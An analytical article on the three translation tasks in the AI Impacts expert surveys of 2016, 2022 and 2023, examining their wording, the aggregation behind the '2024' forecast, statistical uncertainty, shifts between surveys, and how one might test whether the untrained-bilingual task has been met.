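# The translation tasks in the AI Impacts expert surveys: wording and forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023

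## What the surveys asked about translation

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with university collaborators. Each survey included broad questions about machines that outdo people at everything, as well as a list of narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Three of the tasks concern translation, and one of these is the source of the well-known forecast that AI would outperform humans at translating languages by 2024.

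Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They polled researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). For 2022 the organisers selected a random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences, and for 2023 they wrote to authors from six venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). None of the six venues specialises in language, so most respondents were probably not specialists in machine translation.

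Each researcher saw only four randomly chosen tasks, out of 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. If every set of four was equally likely in 2016, about four in five of the people who saw the best-known translation question saw neither of the other two, so they had little chance to notice that the three questions set very different standards.

### "Feasible", and two ways of asking when

All the task questions shared an introduction, which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces. A task counts as "feasible" when "one of the best resourced labs" would need under a year to build a system that does it. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would want to build one.

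The date in a forecast is therefore when some lab could build a system that performs the task, whether or not any lab has built one. The same questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", but the narrow tasks had no such condition, and the only limit on spending was the budget of a very rich lab. The direct question about high-level machine intelligence also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The task questions had no such instruction, so a respondent who feared a war or a collapse in funding could reasonably have given a later date for a task.

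The organisers asked about timing in two forms and gave each form to half of the respondents. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people estimated how many years it would take until a task had a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms should draw out the same belief, but people tend to give later dates in the fixed-years form, which affects any average of the answers. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues list the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but the questionnaire has 10, 20 and 50 for every task, so the 25 looks like a slip.

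### The untrained-bilingual task

The 2024 forecast comes from the question about the untrained-bilingual task. The task requires a machine to produce translations "about as good as" those of a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It must do this "for most types of text" and for "most popular languages", including some "known to be difficult, like Czech, Chinese and Arabic".

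AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, which lists all the tasks, calls them "relatively well specified". That is fair compared with a question about machines that can do everything, but anyone applying the translation task's wording to an actual system will still have to make several decisions.

The phrase "about as good as" sets a standard of rough equality, so a machine passes if it matches the person or falls a little short. The survey does not specify how far short it can fall or who decides, although it does specify a judge or a score for some other tasks. A machine reading aloud has to fool "an expert listener", and a StarCraft program has to win at least half its games against the best humans. For translation, one evaluator could count errors, another could ask readers which of two versions they prefer, and a third could test whether readers understood the text, and the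 three might well disagree about the same system.

The human baseline excludes both professional translators and language learners, since knowing two languages does not by itself make someone good at translating between them. It does not specify whether the person is a native speaker of both languages or only one, or whether they have a dictionary, time to revise, or any knowledge of the subject. A bilingual doctor and a bilingual teenager both fit the description but would translate a drug leaflet quite differently. "Unskilled" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a person has had no training or that they translate badly.

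"Most types of text" limits the task to writing, so a machine that cannot handle speech can still pass. "Most" also allows exceptions, so a system could presumably fail at poetry and puns and still pass. But the question gives no list of types and no rule for weighing them. The result depends on whether genres count equally or are weighted by what people actually need translated, in which case manuals, news and messages would count far more than literature. The question also doesn't specify length, so it covers either isolated sentences or long documents, which are harder because names, pronouns and tone must stay consistent.

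"Most popular languages" can mean the majority of the popular languages or the languages that are most popular. The parallel with "most types of text" favours the first reading, which requires a larger number of languages. Neither reading specifies how to measure popularity. The question also doesn't specify which pairs of languages a system must translate between, and twenty languages make 380 ordered pairs. It doesn't mention English either. A system that works well into and out of English but poorly between Czech and Arabic would qualify if translation to and from English is enough, but not if every pair counts.

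The three named languages, Czech, Chinese and Arabic, do the most to define the task. Success in French and Spanish alone is not enough, and a system that failed in Chinese could hardly be excused by the word "most", because the bracket includes Chinese in the set. Czech has only around ten million speakers, so its inclusion suggests a broad meaning of "popular". The wording leaves unclear for whom the languages are difficult. Languages that are hard for an English-speaking student need not be hard for a machine, whose performance depends heavily on how much training text is available. "Chinese" and "Arabic" also each cover a standard written form and a range of spoken varieties that people write in messages and elsewhere.

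### The Rosetta task and the subtitles task

In the other two questions the difficulty lies mostly in how little the machine has to learn from.

The Rosetta task is named after the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel Greek and Egyptian texts let scholars decipher hieroglyphs. Given one other document that exists in both languages, the machine has to translate a text from "a newly discovered language" into English "as well as a team of human experts". Respondents had to assume that the language is difficult and that every word of the text occurs somewhere in the other document.

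Matching human experts is in one sense a far higher standard than matching an unskilled bilingual. But nobody is fluent in a newly discovered language, so the experts would be linguists working out a puzzle, presumably from the same document. If the document were short, they might do badly, and the machine would only have to do as well as they did. Even if every word in the text appears in the bilingual document, the translator still has to work out which English word each one matches and how the grammar works. It is also unclear whether a differently inflected form counts as the same word, and whether the machine may already be trained on other languages. On a strict reading, the single document could be all the machine gets, but then a system with no prior English would have to learn English from it too. More plausibly, the limit applies only to data about the new language.

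In the subtitles task, the machine has to translate speech in an unfamiliar language "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". It may also use training data for other languages "of the kind used now", such as the same text in two languages or films with subtitles in many languages. It has no dictionary or text that pairs the new language with a known one, unless the films supply it.

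Whether they do depends on what "subtitles in the new language" means:

- If the films are spoken in the new language and captioned in it too, the machine gets endless speech with matching transcripts. It can learn to write down what it hears, but it has to work out the meaning from the pictures and from resemblances to languages it knows.
- If the films are in English, say, and only the captions are in the new language, the machine gets plenty of parallel text. It never hears the language it is supposed to translate from.
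- If the films are spoken in the new language with English captions, the machine gets speech paired directly with its translation. This is much the easiest version and perhaps what many people picture when they think of a foreign film, but it fits the sentence worst.

The researchers evidently expected people to read the task questions differently, because they offered a random group of respondents an optional box for comments on their interpretation. The published questionnaire does not settle how the questions should be read.

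The subtitles task also has no quality level, and it doesn't specify a target language or any human performance to match. Respondents could have imagined anything from a rough gist to the work of a polished interpreter and still answered the question as written. Forecasts for this task are therefore the hardest of the three to check.

### The same words in every survey

The translation tasks have the same wording in the 2016 questionnaire, the table of tasks in the 2018 paper, the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the list of tasks that Grace and colleagues published in 2025. The only difference is a comma after "e.g." in the 2018 table. In the 2016 and 2022 questionnaires, both framings used the same text.

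Other tasks did get light edits. The 2016 question on Atari games said that games such as Frostbite "have posed problems" for a well-known learning system; by 2022 this had become "initially posed problems". The question on sorting long lists of numbers first described what Neural Turing Machines, a type of neural network, had not been able to do, and later what "the original" ones could not do. Both edits updated the background and left the task unchanged. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 questions as "nearly identical" to those of the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues state that all 32 task questions carried over from 2022 were identical.

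Constant wording makes the three surveys comparable, but the meaning of a few phrases depends on the survey date. In the subtitles task, "of the kind used now" referred to the training data of 2016 in the first survey and to that of 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, in the last. The meaning of "one of the best resourced labs" also changed, because the richest labs of 2023 could spend far more on a single system than those of 2016. Both changes make the tasks somewhat easier to accomplish in the later surveys.

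### Labels and headlines

Most people who cite these forecasts use the short names from the two papers instead of quoting the full questions. These names differ between the papers and from the wording of the questions.

| Task | Name in the 2018 paper | Short name in the 2025 paper | Chart label in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained-bilingual | Translate (vs. amateur human) | Translate text nearly as well as a bilingual but untrained translator | Translate text (vs. fluent amateur) |
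| Rosetta | Translate New Language with "Rosetta Stone" | Translate text from a newly discovered language using a bilingual document | Translate text in newfound language |
| Subtitles | Translate Speech Based on Subtitles | Translate new language speech using films with subtitles and existing bilingual data | Translate speech using subtitles |

The survey's untrained-bilingual question was about when AI would equal people who are not good at translating, and it covered only certain texts and languages. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues left out these limits and wrote that researchers predict AI will "outperform humans" in many activities, with translating languages by 2024 as the first example. The caption to the paper's timeline overstates the task further by defining every milestone shown as AI achieving or surpassing "human expert/professional performance". That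 is wrong for translation and for other items on the chart. The laundry task uses the median clothing store employee, and the transcription task uses "a typical human". A reader who stops at the caption will think the experts expected professional-grade translation by 2024.

The authors chose the tasks for that chart by whether a short label could describe them accurately, and they left out both the Rosetta task and the subtitles task. Their label for the untrained-bilingual task, which uses the phrase "amateur human", is reasonable, although an amateur can be a skilled person who works unpaid.

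The 2025 short name errs in the other direction. It uses "nearly as well as", which sets a level just below the person's, where the question has "about as good as", which allows a level slightly above or below. It also replaces "unskilled", which describes ability, with "untrained", which describes education. These distortions are smaller than those in 2018, but someone checking a system against the short name would pass it slightly too early.

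The Rosetta task lost more detail when it was shortened. None of its three labels mentions the team of experts, and "Translate text in newfound language" also omits the restriction to a single document, which is what makes the task hard. VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated a version of that label as one of the tasks AI might soon perform.

Slator, a trade outlet for the translation industry, covered the first paper when it was still a 2017 preprint, and its description of the untrained-bilingual question was closer to what respondents read than the paper's own abstract. It quoted the question in full, remarked that the researchers had "hedged their question somewhat", and gave 2024 as the year for "(amateur) translation". Slator was less careful with the subtitles task, reporting that machines "will overtake humans by 2026", although that question did not compare machines with humans.

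## How answers become a forecast year, and where 2024 comes from

The year 2024 comes from the answers of 42 people. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. The figure was already in the abstract of the preprint, and an appendix explains the method.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each task. Someone in the fixed-probabilities framing might say the untrained-bilingual task had a 10% chance of being feasible after 3 years, 50% after 7 and 90% after 15. Someone in the fixed-years framing might give it a 50% chance within 10 years, 65% within 20 and 95% within 50. These answers mostly concern different years, so they can't be averaged directly. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey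 forecasts of AI timelines?* He explains that combining the two framings requires a full curve for each person, with a probability for every year.

The researchers used gamma curves, a common way to model waiting times. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100% along a path set by two numbers, its shape and its scale. With a shape of 1, it is an exponential curve, which describes the wait for a single event that is equally likely to arrive at any moment. With a shape of 3, it describes the wait for three such events in a row, and the scale is the average wait for each one. A curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 2.6 years reaches 10% after about 2.9 years, 50% after 7 and 90% after 14, which is close to the first set of answers above.

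For each person, the researchers chose the shape and scale by least squares. If the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the best curve F is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that poor fits tended to match two of the answers and neglect the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer in the fixed-probabilities data. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor by this standard. But the aggregate changed little when Adamczewski changed the fitting rule or used curves that pass through all three points, so gamma curves are probably not an important source of error in the 2024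 figure, although the reanalysis did not cover the 2016 answers.

### Averaging the curves

If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the task will be feasible within t years, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for n people, the average is:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This average curve is the aggregate forecast, and it weights every respondent equally. The year people usually quote is 2016 plus T, where A(T) = 50%.

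A few extreme answers would dominate an average of the years at which people expect an even chance. In the 2023 survey's fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for the time until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. Some people had answered "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of such answers, because someone who says "never" contributes 0% in every year that matters.

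The two methods can give quite different dates even without extreme answers. Take a hypothetical survey with two respondents, both with exponential curves. One thinks there is an even chance within 4 years and the other within 16. The average of their years is 10. To find where the average of their curves reaches 50%, we solve:

1 − ½(2^(−T/4) + 2^(−T/16)) = ½

The average curve reaches 50% at T ≈ 7.4 years, when the first person's curve is at 72% and the second person's is at 28%. The optimist's curve rises steeply in the early years, while the pessimist's rises slowly over a long time, so the optimist has more influence on when the average reaches 50%. The pessimist has more influence later on, so the average curve doesn't reach 90% until about year 37, whereas averaging the two people's 90% dates would give year 33.

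Statisticians disagree about which average is better. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares averaging probabilities, as ESPAI does, with averaging the dates at each level of probability. Both give the same mean date, but averaging the dates always produces a narrower forecast. Another option is to take the median probability in each year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that this is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but it is hard to know whether AI researchers meet those conditions. Adamczewski used the median but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and considered the mean a reasonable choice.

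### The 2016 results

The table of tasks in the 2018 paper gives these 50% points for the aggregate forecast:

- Untrained-bilingual task: 8 years, from 42 respondents, hence 2024.
- Subtitles task: 10 years, from 38 respondents, hence 2026.
- Rosetta task: 16.6 years, from 35 respondents. Adding this to 2016 gives 2032.6, and counting from the survey itself, which ran from 3 May to 28 June, gives a date around the start of 2033.

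Grace and colleagues label this column "median". In notes on the paper, AI Impacts explains that the term refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve. It is easy to misread as the middle respondent's answer.

The 2024 forecast is also a weaker claim than the abstract suggests. The aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task by then, so someone who read it correctly in 2016 should not have been very surprised by either outcome.

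### How precise is 2024?

The survey had 352 respondents, but each got only four of the 32 tasks, so we would expect about 44 answers per task. In a group of 42, each person has 2.4% of the weight. If the average curve is rising by about 4 percentage points a year, which is plausible for an 8-year forecast, one respondent switching from "never" to "already possible" would move the forecast about half a year earlier.

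The paper lists no margin of error for individual tasks. For high-level machine intelligence, the researchers estimated one by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from the survey's respondents and measured how much the average changed from one to the next. The bars on their timeline of tasks show the range from the 25% point to the 75% point of the aggregate forecast, not a margin of error, so they would stay about as wide if the survey had a million respondents.

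A rough calculation puts the margin of error for the translation forecast at about two years in each direction. It assumes that the average curve is exponential with a median of 8 years, and that people's probabilities for year 8 have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. That much disagreement is realistic. In the 2023 survey, the middle half of the answers about automating the work of retail salespeople within 20 years ran from 30% to 90%. With 42 people, the standard error of the average is 30/√42, or 4.6 points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points in each direction. Dividing that by the slope of the curve gives about two years. On these assumptions, another random sample of the same size could easily have produced a headline year of 2022 or 2026. The same calculation for the Rosetta task gives a margin of nearly five years.

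Small differences between tasks therefore mean very little. The forecasts of 7.8 years for transcribing speech and 8.2 years for telephone banking don't show that researchers expected translation to arrive between the two. The 2023 survey had around 250 estimates per task, which cuts this kind of error by more than half.

The margin also covers only random sampling error. Of the researchers contacted in 2016, 21% responded, and the rest might have had different views about translation. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. This is reassuring, but the non-respondents' views are still unknown.

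### When some people think the task is already done

An aggregate forecast can point several years ahead even if many respondents think that the task is already feasible. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 30% of respondents think so, and that everyone else has the same exponential curve with a median of 8 years. The first group contributes 100% from the start, so the average reaches 50% when:

0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 2^(−T/8)) = 0.5

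This gives an aggregate of T ≈ 3.9 years, which matches no respondent's view in this survey. Almost a third of respondents think the task is already done, and the rest think it will probably take about twice that long.

More generally, if a share s of respondents think the task is done, the forecast date is 8 × log₂(2(1 − s)) years away. It is 6.8 years away if s is 10% and still 1.1 years away if s is 45%. The forecast reaches the present only when half of the respondents think the task is done. So a future date in an ESPAI chart is poor evidence that researchers agree a task is still undone, especially in the later surveys, as machines improve. The median respondent's answer would be even less informative, since it would stay at 8 years until half of the respondents thought the task was done.

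### The framing effect

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, also tended to give later dates in the fixed-years framing. In the 2023 survey, people in the fixed-years framing put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, twice as far as people in the fixed-probabilities framing did.

AI Impacts published the median answers to the translation questions for each framing in 2016:

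| Task | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | 50% point of the aggregate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained-bilingual | 3 / 7 / 15 | 50% / 65% / 94.5% | 8 years |
| Subtitles | 5 / 10 / 15 | 30% / 50% / 90% | 10 years |
| Rosetta | 10 / 20 / 50 | 20% / 50% / 95% | 16.6 years |

For the untrained-bilingual task, the median forecast for an even chance was 7 years in one framing and 10 in the other. The gap was wider further out, with one half of the sample 90% confident after 15 years and the other only 65% confident after 20. The subtitles task had a larger gap at the even-chance point, which was 10 years in one framing and 20 in the other. The Rosetta task didn't show this pattern. Both groups put the even chance at 20 years, and the fixed-years group was slightly more optimistic about the first 10. With fewer than about 20 people in each group,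 this exception could easily be due to chance.

Grace and colleagues included both framings in the average because they found no clear guidance on which is more accurate. That seems fair, but it makes 2024 a compromise between two groups who were answering in different ways. A survey that used only the fixed-probabilities framing would probably have produced an earlier headline forecast.

The fixed-years framing has a further weakness for tasks that people expect soon, because the first year it asks about is 10 years away. A respondent might give a task a 95% chance within 10 years and 100% within 20 and 50. An exponential curve fits these answers to within a quarter of a percentage point and reaches 50% at 2.3 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 20 fits them just as well but reaches 50% at about 7 years. The respondent may have had a clear view about which was right, but had no way to express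 it in these answers. The 8-year forecast for the untrained-bilingual task falls within those first 10 years, so about half of the curves behind it rely on the assumed gamma shape at the point where we read off the date.

### Why 2023 and 2036 also circulate

Some writers give different years for the same 2016 survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, the blogger Scott Alexander lists 2023 for the untrained-bilingual task, 2026 for the subtitles task and 2036 for the Rosetta task. He calls these years the experts' "median prediction".

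These dates are 2016 plus the raw medians from the fixed-probabilities framing, which were 7, 10 and 20 years. The article's dates match the raw medians for 31 of its 32 tasks, including fractional dates such as 2020.5 and 2024.5. The exception is StarCraft, where the median of 5 years would give 2021 but the article has 2020. The 10% and 90% dates are 2019 and 2031 for the untrained-bilingual task, 2021 and 2031 for the subtitles task, and 2026 and 2066 for the Rosetta task. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI Narrow AI task forecast timeline* (2017) also uses median dates for the three probabilities, so this version of the forecasts has been available for almost as long as the paper's.

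The raw medians are easier to understand because they involve no curves, but they leave out everyone who answered in the fixed-years framing. The two methods differ by only a year for the untrained-bilingual task, which is well within the margin of error, but by more than three years for the Rosetta task. The aggregate date for Rosetta is earlier than the median answer in either framing, probably because, as in the example with two respondents, people with early dates pull the average curve up to 50% sooner.

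Alexander's article also mixes the two methods. It gives 2061 for high-level machine intelligence and 2138 for the automation of all occupations. It calls these dates median answers too, but they are aggregate forecasts. The raw medians were 2056 and 2106.

The number of tasks researchers expected within a decade depends on the method. Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, gives either 16 or 28 of the 32, depending on the framing, while the aggregate forecasts in the paper give 20. Both framings include the untrained-bilingual task, although its median in the fixed-years framing was exactly 50%, just enough to count. Only the fixed-probabilities framing includes the subtitles task, and neither includes the Rosetta task.

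## How the forecasts changed in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the three translation questions in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, just before the forecast date of 2024. Respondents in 2023 predicted a shorter wait for each task than respondents in 2016 had. But the two surveys were seven years apart, so the predicted dates were not necessarily earlier.

### The three surveys side by side

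The later surveys drew many more people, although a slightly smaller share of those invited took part each time.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Answers per translation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 35 to 42 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 90 at most |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | about 250 |

The 2022 figure in the last column assumes that each person got four of the 32 tasks, as in 2016. The true number is probably lower, because only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers in 2022, and the 2023 invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses.

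Grace and colleagues charted the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for each task but did not print the numbers. The table below gives limits on the dates, based on the paper's text and the order of the tasks on the charts. Each entry is for the 50% point of the aggregate forecast.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained-bilingual | 8 years ahead (2024) | later date than in 2023 | about 5 years ahead or less (2028 or earlier) |
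| Subtitles | 10 years ahead (2026) | later date than in 2023 | about 5 years ahead or less (2028 or earlier) |
| Rosetta | 16.6 years ahead (about 2033) | later date than in 2023 | 10 years ahead or less (2033 or earlier) |

The 2028 limit for the untrained-bilingual and subtitles tasks comes from another task, fine-tuning a large language model, which was forecast to have at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Both translation tasks come before fine-tuning in the chart of 2023 forecasts, which is in date order. The limit for the Rosetta task comes from the 2024 preprint, in which Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, none of which involves translation. The 2022 entries are based on a chart that ranks tasks by how much their forecast dates changed. The dates for all three translation tasks moved earlier.

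Anyone who needs exact years would have to calculate them from the anonymised answers, which the researchers have posted on the Open Science Framework, a data repository.

### Years ahead and calendar dates

A forecast can fall in years ahead while its calendar date moves later, because the date moves earlier only if the number of years ahead falls by more than the time between surveys. If researchers had always expected the untrained-bilingual task to be 8 years ahead, its date would have been 2024 in the 2016 survey, 2030 in the 2022 survey and 2031 in the 2023 survey. For the date to stay at 2024, the forecast had to fall from 8 years to 2 and then to 1.

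Based on the limits in the table, the forecast time until the untrained-bilingual task is feasible fell by at least 3 years between 2016 and 2023. It had to fall by 7 years for the predicted date to stay the same, so that date could have moved later by as much as 4 years, or hardly at all. The date for the subtitles task could have moved later by up to 2 years. The date for the Rosetta task can't have moved later by more than a few months, and it may well have moved earlier.

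Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 moved later and forecasts for 3 moved earlier. They don't name the 18 tasks, and it is unclear why there are only 18, because the 2016 survey had 32 tasks and the later surveys repeated all of them. They may have used only the tasks on the 2018 paper's timeline, whose only translation task is the untrained-bilingual one. The figure of 15 out of 18 is therefore weak evidence about translation.

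It is also weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. A survey taken in 2022 can't produce a forecast date before 2022, even if every respondent thinks a task is already feasible. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2016 survey, 8 of the 32 tasks had a median even-chance date before 2022, according to Levermore's (2023) blog post for AI Impacts. Winning the World Series of Poker, for example, had a median of 3 years, or 2019. Levermore judged that AI had reached this milestone by early 2023, but any date from the 2022 survey had to be at least three years later than the 2016 forecast.

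The organisers kept every old task, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. This makes the surveys easier to compare, but it pushes the dates of the easiest tasks later because a forecast can't be earlier than the survey itself. The untrained-bilingual task was close to this limit by October 2023, since its original date of 2024 was only about a year away.

### How much the forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023

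Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 years for this average, but their standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. The average is therefore less precise than reported, though still clearly different from zero if the tasks are treated as independent.

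The average is a shift in calendar dates, so the typical task was about two years closer in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. The researchers appear to count from the survey year, which puts the surveys one year apart. The fieldwork was about 15 months apart, so counting from the actual months would reduce the average shift to about nine months.

The Rosetta task had the second-largest shift, after writing a bestseller, on the part of the chart that covers nearer dates. That part includes 31 of the 32 repeated tasks. The untrained-bilingual task ranked tenth and the subtitles task seventeenth.

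The researchers also tested whether the differences between the two surveys could be due to chance. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding a share of the highest and lowest answers, so a few people who answer "never" can't dominate the result. They tested only the number of years until a 50% chance, as given in the fixed-probabilities framing.

| Task | Shift towards an earlier forecast | Confidence interval | p-value |
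|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained-bilingual | 2.69 years | −2.25 to 7.62 | 0.26 |
| Subtitles | 2.70 years | 0.77 to 4.63 | 0.007 |
| Rosetta | 2.52 years | −0.66 to 5.70 | 0.11 |

The three shifts are almost the same size, but only the interval for the subtitles task excludes zero. The untrained-bilingual task has by far the widest interval, probably because respondents disagreed more about it.

The subtitles task's p-value of 0.0072 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because it is one of 39. If nothing had changed between the surveys, we would still expect about two of the 39 p-values to fall below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive, lowers the threshold to 0.05/39, or 0.0013, and the subtitles task fails. It narrowly passes the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among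 the positive results. Its p-value is the sixth smallest, so its threshold under that procedure is 6/39 × 0.05, or 0.0077.

### Is the shift in years ahead or in calendar dates?

The table of tests doesn't show whether the shifts are measured in calendar dates or in years from the survey, and the conclusion depends on which it is. For high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues describe the same test as comparing the "predicted time until" an even chance, which suggests years from the survey. They also converted any answer given as a calendar year into years from the survey, which supports the same reading.

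The results for other tasks support this reading too. Folding laundry, Angry Birds, sorting long lists and grouping new images have positive shifts of 0.2 to 0.9 years in the tests, but they are among the 11 tasks whose dates moved later. If the shifts were calendar shifts, the dates should have moved earlier. The later dates make sense if the predicted wait for each task shortened by less than a year while a year went by.

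If the tests measure years ahead, the change in calendar dates is each estimate minus one year. The forecast for the subtitles task then moved 1.7 years earlier, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.6. The forecasts for the untrained-bilingual and Rosetta tasks moved 1.7 and 1.5 years earlier, with much wider intervals. All three intervals include zero, so none of the tasks has a clear calendar shift on its own.

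Averaging the three results, weighted by precision, gives a fall of about 2.7 years, plus or minus about 1.5 years. Subtracting a year for the time between the surveys leaves a shift of about 1.7 years in calendar dates, and the interval barely excludes zero. It would include zero if we subtracted the actual gap of 15 months. The calculation also treats the three groups of respondents as independent, although a few people probably answered more than one of the questions. The translation forecasts probably moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the evidence isn't strong.

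These tests also measure something slightly different from the charts, which combine both framings and use whole curves. The forecast for working out the physical laws of a virtual world moved 3.5 years later in the tests but earlier on the chart. Among the translation tasks, subtitles had the clearest test result but the smallest change on the chart.

### Why the forecasts may have moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and GPT-4 in March 2023. The changes in the forecasts fit the idea that these systems impressed people. The forecasts that moved earlier by the most include those for the bestseller and Rosetta tasks, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. Many of the forecasts that moved later are for games or physical work, such as StarCraft, Atari, LEGO and laundry. The forecast for a high school history essay also moved later,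 which seems odd after ChatGPT, but it was already among the nearest and had little room to move earlier.

The ChatGPT explanation still rests only on a match in timing. The 2022 and 2023 samples were mostly different people, so we can't see whether individuals changed their minds. In 2022, AI Impacts set up a panel that asked earlier respondents the same questions they had answered before. A similar panel covering 2022 and 2023 would have tested this explanation much better.

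The survey's expansion from two publication venues to six in 2023 explains little of the change in the translation forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts of people who had published at the original venues with those of everyone else. The two groups differed by 0.50 years on the untrained-bilingual task, 0.19 years on the subtitles task and 0.04 years on the Rosetta task. About 42% of the 2023 sample had published only at the new venues, so including them would have moved the untrained-bilingual forecast by roughly 0.2 years. The two groups differed more on a few other tasks, including by 4.5 years on playing all Atari games.

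The forecasts may also have changed because different kinds of people responded. In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This matters for questions about what the "best resourced labs" could do, because people inside those labs may know of systems that others haven't seen. But it could explain a change between surveys only if the imbalance was different in 2022.

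Data cleaning is an even less likely cause. The researchers excluded about 7.6% of the answers to timing questions in 2023 and 4.2% in 2022, mostly because they were incomplete or because the probabilities fell over time. They also treated "never" differently in 2022, recording it as the longest time anyone else had given, but this would barely affect the average curve if that time was very long. When Grace and colleagues reran the 2022 data with revised code and cleaning, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2060. That is a small change for a forecast 37 years ahead, and the revisions would probably move the forecast for a translation task by only months.

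Random error could plausibly explain any change since 2016, because the original forecast of 2024 had a margin of error of about two years, which is as large as many of the changes.

### The 2019 survey and later rounds

Baobao Zhang, who worked on the 2016 survey, ran a related survey with other colleagues in 2019. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences and got 524 responses. AI Impacts warns that this survey changed many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so much of its data isn't directly comparable. A translation forecast from 2019 would belong in the table above only if its question matched the ESPAI wording, because small changes in wording can move these forecasts by years.

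The 2023 survey is the latest round in the paper Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, and AI Impacts mentions no later one in its account of the series. The 2023 forecasts are now three years old, and the researchers who made them had seen GPT-4 but none of the systems released since.

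## Checking whether the translation tasks have been achieved

The survey's question about untrained bilinguals leaves so much unspecified that anyone checking the forecast has to design a test first. Most published tests compare machines with professional translators rather than untrained bilinguals, so their results need some interpretation before they can be applied to the question.

### A test for the untrained-bilingual task

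A tester could recruit perhaps twenty people for each pair of languages, check that they are fluent in both, and exclude anyone who has studied translation or worked as a translator. The recruits must not use machine translation, or the test would compare one machine with another. The test is harder for the machine if the recruits are native speakers of the target language, since people usually translate better into their native language, or if they have a dictionary and time to revise. The machine's translations should be compared with the typical recruit's, because the best of the twenty may be unusually gifted.

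The machine tested should be the best available, since the question was about what a top lab could build within a year. For the same reason, the task could be feasible even if every public system failed it.

Chinese, Arabic and Czech have to be among the languages, and the tester has to decide how many of the others a machine may fail. The yearly evaluation at WMT, a machine translation conference, gives an idea of how much that decision matters. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with professionals for 15 language pairs, and the best machine matched or beat the professional in 10. Without Icelandic, Estonian and Maasai, which few people would call popular languages, it did so in 9 of 12. Both shares are well over half, but neither would be enough for a tester who takes "most" to mean nine in ten.

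The result of a translation test depends on how much weight each type of text gets, as well as on which types are included. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) averaged the human scores from WMT's 2026 evaluation in two ways. Their own entry came 13th of 44 when they averaged over short passages but 20th when they averaged over documents, because transcripts of speech made up 20% of the passages and 66% of the documents. Translations that people had produced by correcting machine output rose from 8th to 2nd. The survey's task covers only written text, so a tester could reasonably leave out the transcripts.

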